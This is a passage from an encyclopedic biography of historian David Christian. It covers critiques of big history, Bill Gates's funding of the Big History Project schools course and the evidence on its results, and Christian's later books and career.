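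O'Hara's deepest concern was teleology, the assumption that events were heading towards a goal. Christian quoted a joke that hydrogen is a gas which turns into people if you give it enough time. O'Hara answered that "nematodes" or "dead planetoids" would fit the sentence just as well. Hydrogen has turned into many things, and people seem like the outcome only because people are telling the story. Christian warned readers not to think of human language as inevitable, but O'Hara wanted a sustained discussion of teleology. A sequence of eight steps that ends with modern society makes such a discussion more necessary.

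### The grand narrative and its critics

Postmodern critics had begun a wider dispute about whether historians should tell one story of everything, and O'Hara's worry is part of it. Christian kept to his earlier reply that by refusing, academics would only lose their influence. "If historians do not do it, then others will", he wrote in 2005, and he named the biologist E. O. Wilson and the physiologist Jared Diamond, whose large histories had annoyed many historians. He thought historians could contribute their suspicion of neat schemes and their sense of how much depends on chance.

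This is a good reason for historians to take part, but it does not show that Christian's story is fair. His 2009 remark that national histories can be "quite as toxic" as universal ones does not show this either, since both could be harmful.

Christian has a better answer, which draws on the anthropologist W. E. H. Stanner. In 1968 Stanner asked why Australian historians had ignored Aboriginal people, and compared their work to a view from a window placed to exclude part of the landscape. Christian argued that the usual time frames have the same effect. World histories that start with the first civilisations, about 5,000 years ago, marginalise people without states or writing, while a longer frame can include at least 50,000 years of Aboriginal history. But it may still not do them justice, because a history of the species has little space for any particular people.

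The objection about human choice is harder to answer. In *'Big History': the annihilation of human agency*, Frank Furedi complains that big historians give people a very limited role and replace human achievements with biology and chemistry. Hughes-Warrington acknowledges the worry that people get lost at this scale, but suggests that historians have become stuck at the scale that shows individual actions.

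Christian denied that his account was deterministic. "Individual and collective choices are real", he told the teachers in 2005, and he argued that extreme complexity makes human history unpredictable. He also regarded studies of single lives and small communities as a complement to his own work. These replies show that he was not a determinist, but choice is still missing from the book. O'Hara found hardly any political or military leaders in it, and no one from art, philosophy or literature.

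Christian gives conflict some attention. One chapter is about how power over nature became power over people, and two of the lectures deal with the origins of power. But he usually writes about humanity as a whole, which can hide important differences. When he multiplies industrial energy use by the whole population of the world, the calculation leaves out the gap between rich and poor. A historian would need that information to work out who caused the environmental damage Christian describes.

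In a 2014 article summarised in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Story of Big History* (2015), the historian Ian Hesketh argues that big history tells its story much as popular science books do, combining scientific findings with moral lessons and a sense of wonder. He argues that its deeper meanings come from "anthropomorphic projections of an idealized cosmic world" rather than from observation, so the science gives authority to conclusions it does not support. Hesketh's *A History of Big History* (2023) compares the approach with earlier attempts to unite human and natural history, including universal histories and the "evolutionary epic".

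Christian replies that he borrows only the purpose of a creation myth, and that modern dating methods give him evidence earlier universal historians lacked. Baskin (2024), in *Complexity Science and Myth in Big History*, adds that critics wrongly assume a myth must be a fanciful tale about supernatural beings. These points answer people who dislike the word "myth", but they don't answer Hesketh. Radioactive dating can show when the earth formed and when people began to farm, but not that these events belong to one series or that the series has a lesson for the present. A reader could accept every date in *Maps of Time* and still doubt that rising complexity connects the events.

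Every map is a selection made for a purpose, so in 2005 Hughes-Warrington asked a related question: would the world's many creation stories merge, or would one come to dominate the rest? She noted that Christian had not answered it. He later came close to answering in *We Need A Modern Origin Story*, where he described big history as the first global origin story, "not anchored in a particular culture", and equally suited to Beijing and Buenos Aires.

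That is true of the physics, but critics dispute it for the story as a whole. In a 2023 discussion for the GTI Forum, Lisa Sideris argued that such narratives still follow a template from earlier religious and secular thinkers. Karlberg (2023), in *Narratives of Unity*, welcomed versions of big history that help every group to flourish but warned that others might not. In the same forum, Christian cautioned against "simple dichotomies" between modern science and traditional ways of thinking. This is more modest than his claim to a single story for everyone, and it leaves open which parts of his story traditional accounts could change.

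## Bill Gates, the schools course and the later career, 2008–2026

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave up his executive role at the company in 2008. He often watched recorded university courses while exercising on a treadmill, including Christian's *Big History*, which the Teaching Company had released in early 2008. Andrew Ross Sorkin reported in The New York Times in September 2014 that Gates remembered thinking, "God, everybody should watch this thing!"

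A few days after Gates asked for a meeting, Christian, who was still teaching in San Diego, waited nervously in a hotel lobby. He recalled that Gates put him at ease within five minutes. Gates wanted high schools all over America to teach the course, and offered to pay for it himself and take part in the work. He gave Christian his email address and told him to think about it. Christian wrote back that it seemed a good idea.

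Gates funded Big History with his own money rather than through the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, as Education Week (2014) also noted. By September 2014 he had put in $10 million. The foundation had by then spent more than half a billion dollars on education, much of it on large policy projects, so Big History was a small venture by his standards. Sorkin thought Gates wanted something more tangible. Gates had also been frustrated with classroom technology since his student days.

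### Building the course

Christian and Gates adapted the university course for first-year and final-year high school students. Gates hired engineers and designers to build a website that would replace the textbook, with videos, interactive graphics and, at his insistence, digital timelines. Bob Bain, a professor of history and education at the University of Michigan, helped devise much of the curriculum. He compared ordinary schooling to a 500-piece jigsaw puzzle without the picture on the box, because students go from algebra to literature to history and never see how the subjects fit together.

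The first version of the course had 20 units. The team cut it to 10 after hearing from teachers, but kept Christian's order from the Big Bang to the future. The course includes ten "Investigations", in which students read texts, charts and images, then write an essay on a question such as how language makes humans different. They also learn "claim testing", which means asking whether intuition, logic, authority or evidence supports a claim.

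Christian launched the project in 2011 with a TED talk that told the history of the world in 18 minutes. He opened with entropy and went on to the eight thresholds of his recorded lectures, as Physics Today's *Cosmology, physics, and science in general figure centrally in "Big History"* (2014) describes. The talk had more than four million views by September 2014 and has since passed twelve million, according to his publisher, Hachette.

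The talk also brought in teachers. Scott Henstrand, who taught science at the Brooklyn School for Collaborative Studies, watched it and persuaded his principal, Alyce Barr, to try the course. Sorkin visited one of Henstrand's lessons, on extinction. The students watched a short lecture by Christian, then used what they found out about other species to argue about how humans might die out.

Gates had learned from his foundation's work how slowly large bureaucracies move, so he offered the course to individual schools instead of whole districts. He hoped it would grow and improve like a start-up. Few teachers were able or willing to cover both science and history, so some schools had to assign two teachers to one class. Gates still ran into bureaucracy, because the teachers had to persuade their administrators, get the course onto the timetable by spring and spend much of the summer preparing.

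### How far it spread

Sorkin reported that the course started in five high schools in 2011. Education Week (2012) put the number at seven. In *10 years. 1 million students. A brief history of OER Project*, the project's director, Regan, recalled eight teachers, six American and two Australian. The accounts would agree if Sorkin counted only the American schools. By December 2012 there were 87 schools, 50 of them in the United States. Sorkin reported about 1,200 schools and more than 15,000 students for autumn 2014.

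That is about 12 students per school, fewer than an ordinary class, so many schools probably used the course as a small elective or an occasional resource. Growth seems to have slowed after 2014. The Big History Project counted over 1,500 schools in 2017/18, almost 300 more than a year earlier, so the 2016/17 total was close to the 1,200 of two years before.

Regan gave the largest figure, counting one million students and more than 20,000 teachers after ten years, but by then the organisation had become OER Project and also taught world history. It defined use generously too, and in 2020/21 counted a teacher as "active" if they had taken more than a quarter of the course materials from the website or visited it regularly for three months.

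In August 2014 the University of California agreed to accept a version of the Big History course from applicants in place of world history, which made it practical for the state's 1,300 high schools to offer it.

### What students learned

The project's study of the 2017/18 school year is the most detailed evidence of what the course did for students. At the start, middle and end of the course, 4,376 students wrote an essay from a set of sources, with about 45 minutes for each. Graders at Arizona State University scored the essays without knowing who had written them, using criteria the project had drawn up with the University of Michigan. The share of students writing at a "proficient" level or better rose from 15 percent at the start to almost 54 percent at the end. "Proficient" meant an eighth-grade standard, one year below the level the course aimed at. The use of evidence improved most,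 and students in schools with many low-income families made the strongest progress overall.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from big history. Students usually write better after another year at school, and these had practised the same kind of essay all year. The question also differed between the first essay, on why people change their minds, and the last, on whether the "Modern Revolution" had been a good thing. The project said it was not making causal claims, and noted that 40 percent of the students came from one state.

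Phillips and Oster reported in *Summary of OER Project Research 2020/21 School Year* that the share of students writing at a proficient level or better rose from 17 to 47 percent in 2020/21. But the study covered only 484 students in a year disrupted by the pandemic, and software scored the essays. They also reported that growth in 2018/19 had been modest.

The share of students who were satisfied at the end of the course fell from 66 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2018, and the 2018 figure leaves out a district whose students were even less satisfied. Only 24 percent liked it more than their other classes. Among teachers, 91 percent were satisfied, but only 68 answered the final survey, compared with 212 at the start of the year. Christian's undergraduates had filled his lecture hall by choice, but some of these students had to take the course. Barr, for instance, had made it compulsory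 in Brooklyn.

About four years into the project, Regan's team also went back to students who had finished the course two years earlier and found them still using claim testing and the thresholds. The team was delighted at first, then worried, because students two years older should have moved on to harder skills, such as explaining causes and putting events in context. Regan concluded that they needed further courses of the same kind, so the project built a world history course, and OER Project grew out of that. Regan gives no numbers for the follow-up, so it explains the decision to expand but is weak evidence of the course's effects. It does suggest that Christian's framework is easy to remember, which was part of its purpose.

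Sam Wineburg, who studies history teaching at Stanford, doubted that students were learning history at all. He called big history "an important intellectual movement" but thought it a poor substitute for a history course, because it did not teach students to read sources and work out human motives. "What are the primary sources of Big History?" he asked. "The original scientific reports of the Big Bang?" Wineburg had developed his own online history curriculum, but the project's research partly supports him. Phillips and Oster acknowledge that the course uses few primary sources. Only 28 percent of its teachers said they put much emphasis on taking and defending a position about a historical issue, compared with 48 percent in a national sample. OER Project's teachers did, though, report doing more work than the national sample on judging whether a source is accurate.

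Another doubt was how teachers trained in one subject could prepare to teach so many, a question Loewus (2014) raised in *With Help From Bill Gates, 'Big History' to Reach 15,000 Students*. In Michigan Public's *Students in some Michigan high schools learn history of nearly 14 billion years*, Bain said that teachers had videos, help from colleagues and a 24-hour help line. In the 2017/18 survey, 74 percent of teachers said they understood the science and 4 percent said they did not. Some evidence also suggests that the support worked. A year earlier, students had improved more if their teachers had taught the course for longer, and this difference disappeared once the project gave every teacher a new set of writing lessons.

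### The dispute over Gates's role

Diane Ravitch, an education historian at New York University, objected to Gates funding the course. She told Sorkin that history is about clashing points of view, and wondered how Gates would treat the robber barons, the industrialists who built vast American fortunes in the nineteenth century. "Is this Bill Gates's history?" she asked. Sorkin found that the course did not mention robber barons but briefly discussed the unequal distribution of resources.

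Scott Thomas, dean of the School of Educational Studies at Claremont Graduate University in California, was more concerned about expertise. He said critics saw Gates as just someone who had watched a DVD, liked it and had the money to pay for it. The Guardian's *Why the Big History project funded by Bill Gates is alarming* (2014) made the same complaint and also objected that a chronological course puts most of the physics near the beginning, whatever the students' age.

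Much of this distrust was older than the course. Gates's foundation had spent more than $200 million promoting the Common Core, a set of shared standards for American schools, and many teachers felt he had bypassed them. In March 2014 the American Federation of Teachers stopped taking the foundation's money for its innovation fund. Its president, Randi Weingarten, still gave Gates "huge credit" for standing up for public education.

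Joel Klein, who had run New York City's schools and had earlier sued Microsoft for the Justice Department, dismissed the idea that Gates had a hidden agenda. Barr defended the course on its merits, calling the world history it replaced "fact soup". Moore (2014), an Australian teacher who agreed with Ravitch on most things, replied in *gates and christian* that the course was free and that schools could choose whether to use it, unlike a curriculum set by the state.

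Ravitch's suspicion about the content is the weakest part of the case, because Christian had worked out the story and recorded it before he met Gates. Klein's reply addresses only motive, but neither Ravitch nor Thomas had accused Gates of trying to make money. Moore's point about choice is better, though schools, not students, make the choice. None of the replies answers Thomas's objection. Other historians also had ideas for reforming the school curriculum, but Christian's idea got a website, a staff and a help line because Gates happened to like it.

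Gates told Sorkin that the community of teachers would take over the course in about three years. Teachers suggested many of the later changes, but OER Project's staff still decided what to revise and what to retire in 2026.

The course has also moved to younger students. Gates had wanted it in high schools, where Sorkin thought it might eventually replace world history. The current version is "built especially for middle school", according to OER Project, though it still suits the early years of high school. Comb (2026), in *A look ahead*, announced that the older version would leave the platform after July 28, 2026. OER Project kept the older version's main materials as links within the new units and offered teachers the rest on request. World history became a separate course in the same family, so big history now looks more like an introduction to it than a replacement.

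### Return to Macquarie

Christian returned to Macquarie in January 2009, while the schools course was still in preparation. From 2009 to 2013 he also held visiting professorships at Ewha Womans University in Seoul and the University of Vermont. He was the founding president of the International Big History Association, which started in 2010. History News Network's *What "Big History" Misses* reports five conferences in the association's first decade or so, and courses at universities in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. The association launched the *Journal of Big History* in 2017, and the first issue included Christian's essay *What is Big History?*

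Other big historians had already written general accounts, but teachers still needed a standard textbook. Christian, Cynthia Brown and Craig Benjamin wrote one, *Big History: Between Nothing and Everything* (2013). Christian then edited the first volume of the *Cambridge World History* (2015).

Christian directed Macquarie's Big History Institute from 2013 to 2020. There he led twenty academics from all the university's faculties in making *Big History: Connecting Knowledge*, a free online course on Coursera. Specialists again shared the teaching, as they had in his first Macquarie course. By 2018 he was giving all the lectures in the undergraduate course himself, according to Times Higher Education.

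In 2018 the institute also produced a course for primary schools, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The historian & the magnate*. Christian helped create Big History School, Macquarie's set of online courses for children from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. This was separate from the project with Gates. He also supervised doctoral students, which mattered because few people were trained in the subject. David Baker finished a thesis in 2014 on collective learning and the rise of complexity, and later worked on both the Coursera course and Big History School.

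In 2018 Christian taught Russian history again, in a new course on the Soviet Union and what came before and after it. He retired at the end of 2020 and became a professor emeritus.

### Origin Story and Future Stories

*Origin Story: A Big History of Everything* (2018) retells the story of *Maps of Time* for general readers, in eight thresholds that lead to climate change. Christian now describes collective learning in terms of information, which, he told Times Higher Education, gives a species control over energy and resources. Gates put the book on his summer reading list, reported in the World Economic Forum's *5 books Bill Gates thinks you should read this summer* (2018), and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. A scathing review in the London *Times*, quoted on Book Marks' *Origin Story* page, linked the book's view of history to Gates, describing a story whose high point is "a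 big man with the power to reshape the globe". This is unfair as a summary, since Christian barely mentions leaders, but it shows how closely readers had come to associate the subject with its patron.

In *Future Stories* (2022), Christian returns to the case he made in 1991 for discussing the future. His main principle is that ideas about possible futures "must rest on knowledge of powerful trends in the past" (Shelf Awareness, *Future Stories*, 2022). He first compares how bacteria, plants and animals set goals, judge trends and act, as when an *E. coli* cell detects food and swims towards it (Publishers Weekly, *Future Stories*). The comparison has limits, because natural selection has tested the bacterium's methods over countless generations, while forecasts for the next century remain untested. The later chapters reach as far as the merging of galaxies. The book also covers artificial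 intelligence, human evolution and interstellar travel (Macquarie University, *How do we prepare for an uncertain future*, 2023).

### Honours and recent work

Christian won Macquarie University's 2014 research award for the humanities and social sciences for "The Big History Project: Education for the Anthropocene". North Carolina State University awarded him an honorary doctorate in May 2017. According to Macquarie, he is a member of the Royal Society of New South Wales, the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2012, 2014 and 2015, according to Penguin Random House.

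Christian has continued to write in retirement. In April 2023 he published "The trajectory of human history" in the journal *Historical Social Research*. In May he published an essay on big history for the Great Transition Initiative, the network that runs the GTI Forum. He has also written about the Pacific region in deep time for the *Cambridge History of the Pacific*.
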